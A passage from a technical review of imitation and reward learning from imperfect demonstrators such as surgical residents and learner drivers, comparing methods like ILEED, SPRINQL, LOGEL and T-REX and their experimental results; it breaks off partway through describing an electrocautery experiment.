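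ILEED is also hard to apply to the datasets trainees have produced. It requires each recording to be labeled with its operator, and the public versions of LASANA, SurgSync and L2D don't identify the operators. It also assumes that each person's policy stays fixed, so a resident's first and last months would share one description of skill unless the engineer entered them as two people.

### Using a few rankings or skill levels

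If somebody has graded at least some of the attempts, the weights can rest on more than the recordings. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality*, attach a confidence weight to every recorded action and learn the weights by trial. In each round, the program

1. makes a provisional update to the imitation model, using the current weights;
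2. checks whether the updated model ranks a few graded attempts in the right order, and shifts the weights in the direction that would reduce its ranking mistakes;
3. updates the model for real with the new weights.

Zhang and colleagues ranked only 5% of the demonstrations in each dataset, or 10 out of 200 in the smallest experiment. Their method had the highest average score in all four environments, including a real robot arm carrying a bottle past an obstacle. Its lead over the next-best method was statistically significant on the real arm and in one simulation, but not in the other two. The method still came first in one simulation after they removed all the optimal demonstrations. However, the robot-arm demonstrations were handmade imitations of different skill levels, and the rest came from partly trained software.

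*SPRINQL* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2024) introduces a method that requires every demonstration to be sorted into a skill level, with a few from experts at the top. The method first learns a reference reward that gives higher totals to demonstrations from higher levels. It weights each level by its average reference reward, divided by the sum of those averages. Then it trains a policy to match the weighted mixture of behavior, while keeping the reward it infers close to the reference. The policy can still learn from actions common at a low skill level, but they receive less reward than an expert's actions.

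Hoang and colleagues tested SPRINQL on simulated walking robots and robot arms, using demonstrations from three skill levels. For the walking robots, they had 25,000 recorded steps from the lowest level, 10,000 from the middle and only 1,000 from experts. The scores below are averages over six tasks, on a scale where random behavior scores about 0 and an expert about 100.

| Method | Average score |
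|---|---|
| Cloning the experts only | 2.7 |
| Cloning everyone equally | 13.8 |
| Cloning everyone, weighted by level | 15.4 |
| SPRINQL | 67.7 |

Discarding the weaker demonstrators gave by far the worst result of the four. Hoang and colleagues point out that weaker demonstrations still show how the environment responds to actions, and that response is the same whoever acts. Weighting alone improved on plain cloning by less than two points, so most of SPRINQL's advantage came from learning a reward. However, as in the obstacle test, the weaker demonstrations were expert actions with random noise added. SPRINQL also depends on well-identified skill levels, which the experience labels in JIGSAWS do not provide.

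### Driving on tracks with good and bad drivers

Choi, Lee and Oh of Seoul National University tested discounting on simulated driving in *Scalable Robust Learning from Demonstration with Leveraged Deep Neural Networks* (2017). They simulated groups of 20 drivers on a track with other cars. Fourteen drove safely. Three were "inexperienced" and kept to the right of their lane, imitating novices who center themselves, rather than the car, in the lane. Three were "aggressive" and tried to hit the car in front.

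The program did not know which driver was which. It gave each one a number called leverage, from −1 to +1, and searched for the values that made the whole set of demonstrations most probable under a statistical model of driving. The safe drivers came out near 1, the inexperienced near 0.5 and the aggressive near 0. Training then minimized

Σ |γ| (f(x) − γy)²

where x is what the car's sensors register, y is the recorded heading, f(x) is the policy's heading and γ is the driver's leverage. A driver with γ = 0 has no effect. At γ = −1, the policy would learn to steer the opposite way.

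Using only forward-facing sensors, policies trained this way hit no parked cars on straight or curved tracks, while a comparable policy without leverage hit more as the number of parked cars rose. The neural network needed 20,000 demonstrations to do this. When trained on 4,000, it did worse than an older statistical method trained on the same data.

In *Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning with Mixed Qualities of Demonstrations for Autonomous Driving*, Lee, Oh and colleagues (2021) started from a small sample of known expert driving. They trained a network to compress and reconstruct the situations in that sample, then ran the unlabeled driving through it. They gave less weight to situations that the network reconstructed badly, since these were unlike the expert's. They tested this in a racing simulator with 48,000 unlabeled steps, half from an expert program and half from a poorly trained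 one.

With 1,200 labeled expert steps, about half of one drive, the new method scored 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The baseline was generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy until a second network can't distinguish its behavior from the demonstrations. GAIL scored 0.77 on the labeled expert steps alone and 0.56 on all the data, so including the bad driving did lower its score in this case. But with only 100 labeled steps, the new method's score fell to 0.06, because the sample was so small that the program also treated good driving as unfamiliar and discounted it.

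### Random slips and shared habits

Most of these experiments used demonstrators whose faults were random or who were in the minority. But beginners have had the same lessons and misjudge the same things, and they may outnumber everyone else in a training dataset.

A policy trained to minimize squared distance from the demonstrations learns their average, so the type of error matters. If learner drivers wander to both sides of the lane, their deviations cancel and the average stays in the middle. But if 30 learners all drive 30 centimeters to the right of center and 10 instructors drive down the center, the cloned policy drives 22.5 centimeters to the right, and more recordings with the same mix won't change that. Giving the learners' data a weight of 0.2 reduces the offset to about 11 centimeters.

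ILEED's random-action term fails in the same way. In the worked example of 40 attempts, with four possible actions, if everyone's errors fall evenly on the three wrong actions, the best fit gives each trainee an expertise of about 0.5 and yields a policy that errs at most 5% of the time. If all the errors are the same wrong action, the best fit gives everyone an expertise close to 1, because a lower expertise would predict errors on the other two wrong actions, which nobody made. The resulting policy errs 31% of the time, just as plain cloning does. Data from other situations can help if the same trainees act erratically there, but not if they are consistent throughout. For continuous actions such as steering, ILEED models a weaker demonstrator's actions as more spread out around the right action, so it cannot represent a consistent bias to one side.

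Bedi (2026), in *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, compared the two types of error. In a simple simulation, a robot arm picked up an object and carried it to a goal. Bedi spoiled 40% of the demonstrations, then used seven automatic scores to filter them. Every policy trained on exactly 150 demonstrations, so the amount of data could not explain differences between policies. In one condition, the faults were disturbances such as shaking and recordings that ended early. In the other, the arm dropped the object partway to the goal.

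| Training data | Shaking and similar faults | Dropping the object |
|---|---|---|
| Clean demonstrations only | 72.0% | 62.7% |
| Spoiled set, best filter | 71.3% | 48.0% |
| Spoiled set, smoothness filter | 70.0% | 27.3% |
| Spoiled set, no filter | 55.3% | 36.0% |

Filtering almost completely repaired the damage from shaking. When the fault was consistently opening the gripper too soon, the best filter closed only 45% of the gap in success rate (Bedi reports a third, but the published success rates give 45%). The smoothness score did worse than chance at spotting this fault, rating a spoiled demonstration above a clean one about three times in four, because an arm can move smoothly and still open its gripper too soon. Bedi ran each condition only three times, and the results for shaking varied widely, so the exact percentages could change. Bedi also chose the two faults partly because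 one leaves traces in the arm's movements and the other doesn't. Even so, the results are a warning for anyone who plans to filter surgical recordings by smoothness.

Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, tried to repair ILEED with a version that infers rewards, called IRLEED. It keeps the Boltzmann model but gives each person two faults instead of one:

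P(a | s, i) ∝ exp(βᵢ Qᵢ(s, a))

As before, βᵢ is how reliably person i picks what seems best to them. The values Qᵢ come from the true reward plus a personal distortion εᵢ. A trainee driver who consistently brakes late might have a high βᵢ and an εᵢ that lowers the value they place on a safe gap. The program fits the shared reward and everyone's βᵢ and εᵢ together, and gives more weight to people with a high βᵢ when it updates the shared reward.

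On a simulated lunar landing, Beliaev and Pedarsani separately controlled how erratic the demonstrators were and how distorted their goals were. When the demonstrators were erratic but had the right goal, ILEED reached 1.06 times the best demonstrator's score and IRLEED reached 1.18 times. When they were consistent but had distorted goals, ILEED fell to 0.85 and IRLEED scored 1.14. Modeling systematic error therefore helps, but it does not always make bad data worth using. On a simulated hopping robot, IRLEED learned less from a mixture of one expert run and two weaker ones than from the expert run alone.

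IRLEED still can't detect a habit that everyone shares. Beliaev and Pedarsani drew each simulated person's distortion at random, so people tended to be wrong in different ways. If all the learners undervalue a safe gap by the same amount, the data looks exactly as it would if the gap mattered less. The program also penalizes large personal distortions, which pushes it towards building the common habit into the shared reward. Correcting this requires outside information, either from a few demonstrators known to be free of the habit or from someone who grades the attempts.

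The program found a systematic habit among Choi and colleagues' inexperienced drivers, but 14 of the 20 drivers were safe. Lee and colleagues say that this line of work assumes the expert's policy is the dominant pattern in the data. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) makes the same point about robust imitation learning, which is designed for noisy demonstrations. In LASANA, by contrast, students far outnumber clinicians.

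Real trainees make both random and systematic errors. In JIGSAWS, novices' departures from the accepted order of steps looked random, which is the kind of error ILEED is suited to. But when surgeons pulled the suture through with the left hand, they usually did what was marked as an error, so a policy that followed the majority would copy it.

### Choosing whom to record

Li Auto, a Chinese carmaker, appears to train its self-driving system on only the 3% of its data that comes from "experienced drivers." LongPort's *Li Auto wants to arm wrestle with Tesla*, an undated article on an investor site, attributes this claim to the company's Lang Xianpeng. The report is second-hand, and the benefit would depend on how Li Auto identifies such drivers. Yaak's expert label in L2D reflects a similar preference for experienced drivers.

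A company with 800,000 car owners would still have enough data after that cut, since 3% of their driving is about as much as 24,000 owners do. The same cut would leave three trials in JIGSAWS. Surgical data may become less scarce, however. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) describes a small recorder that fits on a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments, so engineers can collect demonstrations for a robot during non-robotic operations. If hospitals adopted such recorders widely, developers could be more selective about whose work to copy.

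Elsewhere in robotics, there is pressure to use more novice data rather than remove it. *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026), a study of people controlling robot hands, predicts that imitation learning will rely increasingly on novices as datasets grow. The study assesses novices' demonstrations by how consistently they repeat a task. This is a sensible check for shakiness, but a novice with a firmly established bad habit would pass it.

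### What expert recordings leave out

The main objection to this view is that experts rarely get into trouble, so their recordings seldom show how to get out of it. Removing trainee data can worsen the distribution shift that *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) describes in cloned drivers, because the trainees' recordings may include the only examples of situations the experts never encountered. Discounting trainee data that doesn't resemble an expert's has the same drawback. The network that Lee and colleagues trained on expert driving would tend to give little weight to a recording of a car sideways across the lane, even if the learner is correcting the skid well.

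Bad driving can be useful even without a correction. In *MixGAIL*, Lee, Kim and colleagues gave a simulated racing car expert drives along with drives that ended in crashes or skids, and rewarded it for staying closer to the expert drives. It reached 95% of the expert's performance in about a quarter fewer training steps than a car trained with GAIL on twice as much expert driving. The car learned from the bad drives which situations to avoid, but it would need recovery demonstrations to learn what to do once it was in one.

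## The case that improvement over time reveals the goal

"Learning from a Learner" uses a trainee's mistakes as evidence of their goal, whereas methods that discount trainee data try to ignore them. When a learner driver gives up braking late, the change suggests that late braking serves their goal less well than the alternatives, and the speed of the change may suggest by how much. An instructor's recordings cannot provide this evidence, because the instructor gave up braking late years ago.

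The idea goes back to the early days of inverse reinforcement learning. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, quote a question that Stuart Russell raised in 1998: can an observer determine the reward function "by observation during, rather than after, learning"? They answer yes for a very simple kind of task, the multi-armed bandit, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown average payoffs. The observer sees the picks but not the payoffs. A learner who already knew the best option would pick it every time, and the observer would find out nothing about the rest. A learner who is still finding out tries them all and drops the worst ones soonest. Under standard learning rules, the number of times they try an inferior option is roughly proportional to

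log T / Δ²

where T is the number of rounds and Δ is how far the option's payoff falls short of the best. An option that falls short by twice as much gets about a quarter as many tries, so the picks carry information about the size of the gaps as well as their order.

Guo and colleagues also proved that, whatever method the observer uses, the worst-case error in an option's estimated payoff shrinks no faster than one over the square root of the number of tries. Halving the error therefore takes at least four times as many tries. For a learner driver, that could mean braking late many more times.

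Some learners reveal almost nothing. For example, a resident might practice three kinds of knot equally often because the course requires it, and then adopt the one that worked best. The practice record would look the same whatever the knots were worth, so only the final choice is informative. The observer also has to know how the learner learns. If the observer just counts tries and applies the formula above, the error never shrinks to zero, because the constant of proportionality varies between options. Each estimator that works in the paper assumes that the learner follows a particular, known algorithm.

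### A learner driver at a give-way line

To see how an observer might use a change in behavior, suppose a learner driver approaches give-way lines in one of three ways, and the proportion of each changes between two lessons.

| Action | Lesson 1 | Lesson 2 | Ratio | Logarithm of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake late | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.75 | −0.29 |
| Brake in stages | 0.30 | 0.33 | 1.10 | 0.10 |
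| Slow early and look | 0.10 | 0.22 | 2.20 | 0.79 |

Assume that between lessons the learner multiplies the probability of each action by exp(η r), where r is the action's reward and η is the speed of learning, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. If Z is the rescaling factor,

ln(π₂(a) / π₁(a)) = η r(a) − ln Z

Since ln Z is the same for all three actions, the last column of the table ranks them by reward. Slowing early ranks highest, although the learner still does it least often.

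By contrast, a policy cloned from lesson 2 brakes late 45% of the time, and one that always takes the learner's most common action brakes late every time. Ordinary reward inference would also rate late braking as the best option. If the learner kept updating in the same way, they would slow early 89% of the time after four more lessons. A machine using the reward inferred from the learner's improvement could slow early without those lessons.

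However, changes are harder to measure than levels. If each lesson included 20 give-way lines, the learner would have slowed early about twice in the first lesson and four times in the second. The standard error of the logarithm would be about 0.79, as large as the estimate. With 100 give-way lines per lesson, the standard error would fall to 0.35.

### Deriving a reward from one improvement

Most tasks involve a series of actions, each affecting the next situation. *Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019) gave the approach its name and showed how to infer a reward in such tasks. It models the learner as seeking reward while keeping some variety in their behavior, with a number α setting how much the variety is worth. A discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

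Suppose the learner's current policy is π₁. They value each action by its immediate reward plus what would follow if they carried on with π₁:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[Q(s′, a′) − α ln π₁(a′ | s′)]

Here s′ is the next situation, a′ is the action that π₁ picks there, and E stands for the average over both. The learner then makes what reinforcement learning researchers call a soft policy improvement, in which they switch to a new policy that favors the actions with higher values:

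π₂(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) / α) / Z(s)

This is the Boltzmann model with β = 1/α, applied to values the learner calculated under their old policy. An observer who knows both the old and new policies can invert the calculation.

1. Taking logarithms gives α ln π₂(a | s) = Q(s, a) + g(s), where g(s) = −α ln Z(s) depends on the situation but not on the action.
2. Adding g(s) to every Q-value has the same effect as replacing the reward r with r̄(s, a) = r(s, a) + g(s) − γ E[g(s′)]. The extra terms, known as shaping, don't change which policy is best, because they cancel out from one step to the next.
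3. So α ln π₂ is the value of each action under the reward r̄ and the old policy, and it must satisfy the same equation as Q: α ln π₂(a | s) = r̄(s, a) + γ E[α ln π₂(a′ | s′) − α ln π₁(a′ | s′)].
4. Averaged over the actions π₁ would take, ln π₁ − ln π₂ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(π₁ ‖ π₂), a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Rearranging gives

r̄(s, a) = α ln π₂(a | s) + αγ E[KL(π₁(· | s′) ‖ π₂(· | s′))]

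The first term gives a high reward to actions that the improved policy favors. The second adds reward to actions that lead to situations where the learner's behavior has changed a lot, because the learner judged each action by what would follow under their old habits. If those habits were poor in the next situation, an action leading there needed a higher immediate reward to look attractive.

The formula leaves some of the usual ambiguity, because it recovers the reward only up to shaping, but every reward it allows has the same best policy. It also doesn't justify the calculation at the give-way line. If the approach to the line were the whole task, there would be no next situation, so the second term would vanish and the inferred reward would be α ln π₂, which ranks late braking best. In such a task, a learner who made soft policy improvements would reach their final behavior in a single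 update, so the formula treats the 45% share for late braking as a settled preference. The two calculations are sure to agree only if the learner started by choosing all three actions equally often.

### How well the observer did

Jacq and colleagues first checked the formula on a small grid where they knew both policies exactly. The learner moved at random and then made one soft policy improvement, which raised its score from −19.7 to 0.72. An observer that optimized the inferred reward scored 5.68, the highest score possible.

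In a more realistic version, the observer had to estimate the policies from 1,000 actions recorded after each update. It also assumed the wrong α (0.7 instead of 0.3), and three of the four learners did not make soft policy improvements.

| How the learner improved | Learner's best score | Observer's score |
|---|---|---|
| Soft policy improvement | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| Soft value iteration | 3.59 | 4.73 |
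| Q-learning | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| Random steps towards the best policy | 1.76 | 3.95 |

The observer did better than three of the learners. It scored slightly below the learner that used Q-learning, a common method that updates its estimates after each action. But both scores varied so much between runs that the difference could be chance.

Jacq and colleagues then tested their method on simulated robots, stopping each learner before it had mastered the task. On a scale where the learner's starting policy scores 0 and its last observed policy scores 1, the observer scored 1.54 with a reaching arm, 1.53 with a four-legged robot and 1.40 with a running robot. Besides the direction of the learner's change, the method relied on cloning the learner's last recorded attempt to get an initial guess at the reward, and it also used a clone as the observer's starting policy.

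With a one-legged hopping robot, the observer scored −0.99, far worse than the learner's starting policy. Jacq and colleagues suspect that this happened because the robot often fell over early in training and stayed down, and the observer mistook lying on the ground for one of the learner's goals. This is worrying for learning from beginners, whose early attempts often end badly.

### Learners who follow a gradient

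Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, object that people make mistakes as they learn and may not improve steadily. Their method, LOGEL, assumes instead that the learner adjusts their policy in the direction that would raise their expected reward fastest. A step in that direction can overshoot and make performance worse, so LOGEL can handle learners who sometimes get worse.

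LOGEL also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features that the engineer has chosen, such as time taken and crashes. If θₜ is the set of numbers that defines the learner's policy at step t, the learner's update is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + ηₜ ∇ψ(θₜ) ω

where ω is the list of feature weights, ηₜ is the speed of learning, and ∇ψ(θₜ) records how the expected total of each feature would change with each number in θₜ. The observer looks for the weights that best explain the steps the learner took, by minimizing

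Σ ‖θₜ₊₁ − θₜ − ηₜ ∇ψ(θₜ) ω‖²

This is ordinary least squares, the method for fitting a line to points. Recordings don't show θ directly, so LOGEL first clones a policy from each batch of attempts to estimate it. It then alternates between estimating the learning speeds and estimating the weights until both stop changing.

The inferred reward depends heavily on the choice of learning rule. The table below shows the rewards inferred under three rules from the same two lessons at the give-way line. For the gradient rule, it assumes a policy with one adjustable number per action. Rewards are relative to braking late, and each row has its own units, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

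| Assumed learning rule | Brake late | Brake in stages | Slow early and look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by exp(η r) | 0 | 0.38 | 1.08 |
| Follow the gradient | 0 | 0.47 | 6.71 |
| Soft policy improvement | 0 | −0.31 | −0.72 |

Under the gradient rule, a rarely chosen action has little influence on the learner's expected reward, so its probability normally changes slowly, and only a very large reward could explain a jump from 10% to 22%. Soft policy improvement reverses the ranking, so an observer who doesn't know which rule the learner follows can't be sure whether these lessons show a driver who values caution.

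In experiments, LOGEL was less sensitive to the learning rule than this example might suggest. On a grid with five kinds of terrain, it recovered the weights of four learners, only one of which followed the gradient. The method of Jacq and colleagues failed on the gradient learner and needed more updates than LOGEL for two of the others. Ramponi and colleagues also tested behavioral cloning, which could do no better than the latest policy it copied. On the hopping robot, LOGEL found a good reward where the method of Jacq and colleagues had failed. However, LOGEL used features that Ramponi and colleagues had picked for the task, such as how far the robot had moved, while the older method had to learn its reward with a general neural network.

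In the most relevant test of LOGEL, described in the paper as preliminary, a simulated car must join a road with higher priority. The learner updated a set of driving rules ten times, and LOGEL inferred how much weight the learner gave to four features.

| Feature | True weight | Inferred weight |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 0.0017 | 0.0401 |
| Jerky acceleration | 0.0003 | 0.0174 |
| Harsh slowing | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
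| Crash or breach of safety limits | 0.9980 | 0.9424 |

Ramponi and colleagues describe the inferred weights as quite similar to the true ones. LOGEL did identify crashes as by far the most important feature, but it got the trade-off between crashes and time badly wrong. A crash is as bad as about 590 time steps of delay under the true weights, but only about 24 under the inferred ones. Suppose the car could save ten time steps by pulling out early. Ignoring the other two features, this would be worthwhile under the true weights only if the chance of a crash were below 1.7%, but under the inferred weights it would be worthwhile at anything up to 43%. A car that optimized the inferred reward could therefore be dangerous, even though the two sets of weights look alike.

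More updates from the same learner may not fix such errors. Ramponi and colleagues proved a bound on LOGEL's error with one term that shrinks only when the observer has more recordings of each version of the policy. That term had little effect in their grid experiments, but there the researchers could generate as many attempts as they wanted.

### Learners who change with every attempt

People keep learning as they practice, so an observer can't record several attempts at the same level of skill. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) therefore groups consecutive attempts into bundles and clones one policy from each. It still assumes that the learner follows the gradient, but it replaces the weighted sum of features with a neural network, so the engineer doesn't have to choose the features. However, the learner must learn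 slowly, and the observer must know the speed of learning and see every situation and action.

Larger bundles give the cloning step more data but blend policies that differ more. In their main test, Sivakumar and colleagues split the learner's 5,000 attempts to cross a seven-by-seven grid into bundles of 15, which gave 333 full bundles. A new policy trained on the inferred reward averaged 57.8 points, compared with 57.5 for one trained on the true reward. With only the first 750 attempts, the observer could begin to recover the shape of the reward. Its estimates were least certain for squares the learner seldom visited.

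The observer can't see the structure of the learner's neural network, so Sivakumar and colleagues tried several guesses. Guessing half or one and a half times the learner's number of hidden units made no difference, but guessing double cut the average score to 46.9. No one knows what structure would be right for a surgical resident.

They also proved a bound on the cloning error, but it is of little use for their own experiment. At the settings they used, the bound is below the largest possible error only if each attempt changes the learner's action probabilities by less than 0.002 percentage points. At that rate, 5,000 attempts would change them by at most nine points, far too little to learn the task from scratch. The theory therefore doesn't explain the good scores measured in the experiment.

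### When a learner says more than an expert

In Giles and Chan's simulations, an observer failed to recognize the true reward when it wrongly assumed that a learner's policy was fixed. When the observer correctly accounted for the learning, learners were sometimes more informative than demonstrators who followed a fixed Boltzmann policy.

Their simplest example has two buttons and two kinds of fruit. Button A usually gives an apple and button B usually gives a banana, but each gives the other fruit with probability ε. An observer sees which button the person presses and which fruit comes out, and wants to know which fruit the person prefers. Suppose the person likes apples, the right fruit is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0, and β = 2. A fixed demonstrator who knows the odds presses A 83% of the time when ε = 0.1, but only 60% of the time when ε = 0.4. At ε = 0.5 the buttons are equivalent,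 so the observer learns nothing from the choice.

A learner who doesn't know the odds starts by pressing a button at random. If they get an apple and like it, they are more likely to press the same button again, and if they get a banana, they tend to switch. Their second press is a reaction to a fruit the observer saw, so it is informative at any value of ε.

Giles and Chan then built a small environment with four possible reward functions that all led to the same fixed Boltzmann policy, so no number of demonstrations from a fixed demonstrator could have distinguished them. But after watching a fairly reliable learner (β = 5) make 500 attempts, the observer was practically certain which reward function was correct.

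Learners are not always more informative than fixed demonstrators. On a five-by-five grid, the learner was more informative when both were erratic (β = 2), but the fixed demonstrator was more informative when both were reliable (β = 10). In randomly generated environments, a single attempt by a learner revealed less than one by a fixed demonstrator, but the learner's attempts revealed more in total. Giles and Chan explain that a fixed demonstrator repeatedly shows what near-optimal behavior looks like, which is very informative, while a learner's reactions provide many smaller pieces of information about the outcomes the learner has met so far.

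The observer in these tests knew how the learner learned. To see how much that mattered, Giles and Chan varied λ, a number that sets how much the learner relies on the rewards that followed an action rather than their own estimates of what would follow. When the true value was 0.5, an observer that assumed any value from 0 to 0.8 still gave the correct reward function a probability of at least 20%, up from 4% at the start. Only the most extreme mismatches did as badly as ignoring learning. The opposite mistake, treating a fixed demonstrator as a learner, also left the probability barely above 4%.

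This result is encouraging, but the test was mild because the observer assumed the right family of learning rules and had only one number wrong. A resident who learns by copying a senior surgeon, or a driver who changes because the instructor told them to, would match the observer's assumptions much less closely.

### What an observer can be sure of

Abdel Sadek and colleagues asked what an observer can guarantee while assuming as little as possible about the learner. Their work is entirely theoretical and covers two kinds of learner.

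A no-regret learner's average performance approaches that of the best fixed choice. Regret is the total reward the learner has missed by not making that choice from the beginning. If regret after T steps is at most f(T), and f(T) grows more slowly than T, the average regret per step tends to zero. For example, a learner with f(T) = √T misses at most 100 points in 10,000 steps, or 0.01 per step.

For such a learner, the observer can use a very simple rule, which is to guess that the last action the learner took is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measure the guess by its best-response error, the total reward lost by someone who always takes the action that the current guess ranks highest. That person would be copying the learner one step behind, so they lose what the learner loses, plus at most 1 point for the first step, when there is nothing to copy. The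 total is at most

1 + f(T)

If the task has several situations, the 1 becomes the number of situations, since the observer needs a first example in each.

This guarantees only that copying a learner's latest action works well in the long run if the learner does. Early on, the observer would copy the late braking too. The guessed reward also contains nothing about trade-offs, such as how much worse it is to hit a pedestrian than to arrive late.

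No method can do better on that score without stronger assumptions. The proof uses a learner who takes the same action every time. This learner has no regret whether that action is the only good one or all actions are equally good, and the observer sees the same recording in both cases. With three actions, the two possibilities are rewards of (1, 0, 0) and (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), so even the best single estimate is off by a third of the scale in at least one case. More recordings don't help, because they would all be the same.

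The second kind of learner makes choices according to the Boltzmann model, using estimates of the rewards that become accurate over time. Now the observer can recover the values. It counts how often the learner has taken each action so far and sets

R(a) = (1/β) ln(share of action a) + constant

Abdel Sadek and colleagues measure error in the max norm, which is the error on the action the observer gets most wrong. If the learner's total error grows like √T, the observer's average error per step falls roughly like 1/√T. The constant remains unknown, so they fix it by assuming that the observer knows the sum of the rewards.

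This works because an erratic learner occasionally takes inferior actions, and takes the worst ones least often. But the observer must know β, and the bound gets weaker as the rarest action gets rarer. If the learner takes some action only once in 1,000 times, the bound is about 1,000 times looser than the shares alone would imply. The bound doesn't apply until the learner has tried every action at least once. In driving, the actions whose penalties matter most, such as pulling out in front of a truck, are ones a learner should almost never take.

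Neither of these strategies uses the direction of change. One copies the latest action, and the other counts actions regardless of when they happened. Across the two lessons at the give-way line, the counting rule would rank late braking best, because the learner braked late on just over half of all approaches. The rule's guarantee depends on recording long enough after the learner improves that the early mistakes no longer matter. The theorems support learning from someone who becomes good at a task, but they don't show that improvement reveals anything the final behavior would not.

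### Recovering beliefs instead of rewards

Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, set a more modest target. They try to recover what the learner currently believes about the options, whether or not the beliefs are true. In their model, the learner picks option a with a probability that depends on its estimated payoff μₐ and their uncertainty σₐ about it:

qₐ = v((μₐ − κ) / σₐ)

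The function v is known and always increasing, and κ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The observer can work out σₐ from how often the learner has tried each option. Inverting v then gives μₐ − κ for each option, and subtracting one option's result from another's removes κ and leaves the difference the learner believes there is between them.

The method works best while the learner is still undecided. Suppose v is the cumulative normal curve. Mistaking a probability of 40% for 41% shifts the inferred estimate by about 0.03 times the learner's uncertainty, but mistaking 1% for 2% shifts it by about 0.27 times. Once the learner has settled on one option, small errors in the observed probabilities therefore cause large errors in the inferred beliefs. For this reason, Petriconi and colleagues use only the rounds in which the learner had a reasonable chance of choosing either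 of the options they compare, and a quick learner leaves few such rounds.

The difference between beliefs and rewards matters for trainees. A driver who thinks late braking is safe will act on that belief, and the method would recover the mistake. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) takes the opposite approach and aims at the true goal, looking for the whole set of rewards under which ideal behavior would be optimal. One of its guarantees requires wide coverage of possible situations instead of a near-perfect demonstrator, and trainees may well provide that coverage.

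### From simulated learners to people

All the learners in these experiments were computer programs. Guo and colleagues used real data on battery charging and gene expression, but only to provide the payoffs for simulated learners. Ramponi and colleagues name drivers learning a new circuit as a future application. Giles and Chan call for experiments with real people, but explain that these are difficult because nobody knows a real person's true reward function or learning rule, so the observer's answer can't be checked. *Inverse Contextual Bandits* (2021), a study of how behavior evolves over time, draws on research into liver transplants and may help extend this work to medicine, though choosing between options is a much simpler problem than moving a needle.

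A trial on real trainees would have far fewer attempts to learn from. The observers had 181 or more attempts in Giles and Chan's grid experiment and 5,000 in Sivakumar and colleagues' experiment. Each surgeon in JIGSAWS made at most five attempts at a task, and each resident who finished the study by Sharon and colleagues made 18. One attempt at suturing contains thousands of motion samples, but samples taken a hundredth of a second apart add little information because they are almost identical. Pooling the residents would help only if they shared a goal and learned in similar ways. L2D has much more driving data, but no driver identifier to link one learner's attempts.

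## The case that graded imperfect attempts can teach the goal

People can often judge a performance that they couldn't give themselves. If a machine can learn a goal from such judgments, it can do so without a good demonstration, using only attempts of varying quality and someone to say which were better. The grader doesn't have to know who made an attempt or when, so LASANA's missing names and dates, which rule it out for learning from a learner, aren't a problem here. Training programs already produce grades, since surgical educators score residents' exercises and driving instructors track their pupils' mistakes.

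### Turning a ranking into a reward

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced a widely used method called T-REX. It starts with attempts ranked from worst to best and trains a neural network to give each situation a score. If R(i) is the sum of the scores in attempt i, the model's probability that a grader prefers attempt j is

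P(j beats i) = exp R(j) / (exp R(i) + exp R(j))

This is the Boltzmann model with β = 1, applied to two whole attempts instead of two actions. Training minimizes

−Σ log P(j beats i)

over all pairs in which the grader put j above i. If the better attempt has a total of 3 and the worse one a total of 1, the model gives the grader's choice a probability of 88%, and the pair adds 0.13 to the loss. If the totals are the wrong way round, the pair adds 2.13, and training pushes the scores towards the grader's order.

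A ranking of m attempts contains (m² − m)/2 pairs, so 30 attempts yield 435. The pairs add no information to the ranking, but they give the network many constraints to satisfy. T-REX creates more examples by cutting attempts into short clips and assuming that a clip from a better attempt is better. Brown and colleagues made 6,000 pairs of clips from 12 attempts in most of their video-game experiments.

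The learned reward can then guide reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error and may end up better than any recorded attempt. Suppose three attempts at a suture involved six, four and two regrips of the needle, and a grader ranked them in that order, from worst to best. A policy cloned from the best attempt would regrip twice. But a reward of −1 per regrip explains the ranking and implies that a suture with no regrips would be better than any of the three.

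T-REX learned from attempts by partly trained software on eight Atari games and beat the best attempt in seven. In Breakout, the best attempt scored 32 and the T-REX policy averaged 221. But in Hero, the best attempt scored 13,235 and the policy scored zero. In Q\*bert, the policy scored 32,346, compared with 800 for the best attempt, by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that appeared in none of the recorded attempts. Unexpected tricks are harmless in a video game, but a hospital would want to know about them before using a robot on patients.

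Brown and colleagues also trained T-REX on recordings of human novices, ranked by their true game scores, and it beat the best novice in three of five games. In a separate test, paid online workers ranked the software's attempts, and T-REX outperformed the software in five of eight games. Neither test combined novice attempts with human grades, which training a system on residents or learner drivers would require.

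### The electrocautery experiment

*Reward Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations with Applications in Surgical Electrocautery* (Karimi, Ho and colleagues, 2024) applied T-REX to electrocautery, in which a surgeon cuts tissue with an electrically heated tool. The robot had to bring the tool to the points where one piece of tissue was attached to another.

They simulated two versions with a da Vinci arm. In the first, the attachment points were two spheres that disappeared when the tool reached them. In the second, a fixed routine pulled back a sheet of tissue that was attached at one point, and the robot had to work out where that point was from the shape of the sheet. Training had three stages:

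1. A depth camera recorded a point cloud, which is a set of points in space on the visible surfaces. An encoder compressed 256 of these points into a list of 256 numbers, and a decoder tried to rebuild the points from the list. Training reduced the mismatch, so the numbers came to describe the shape of the scene.
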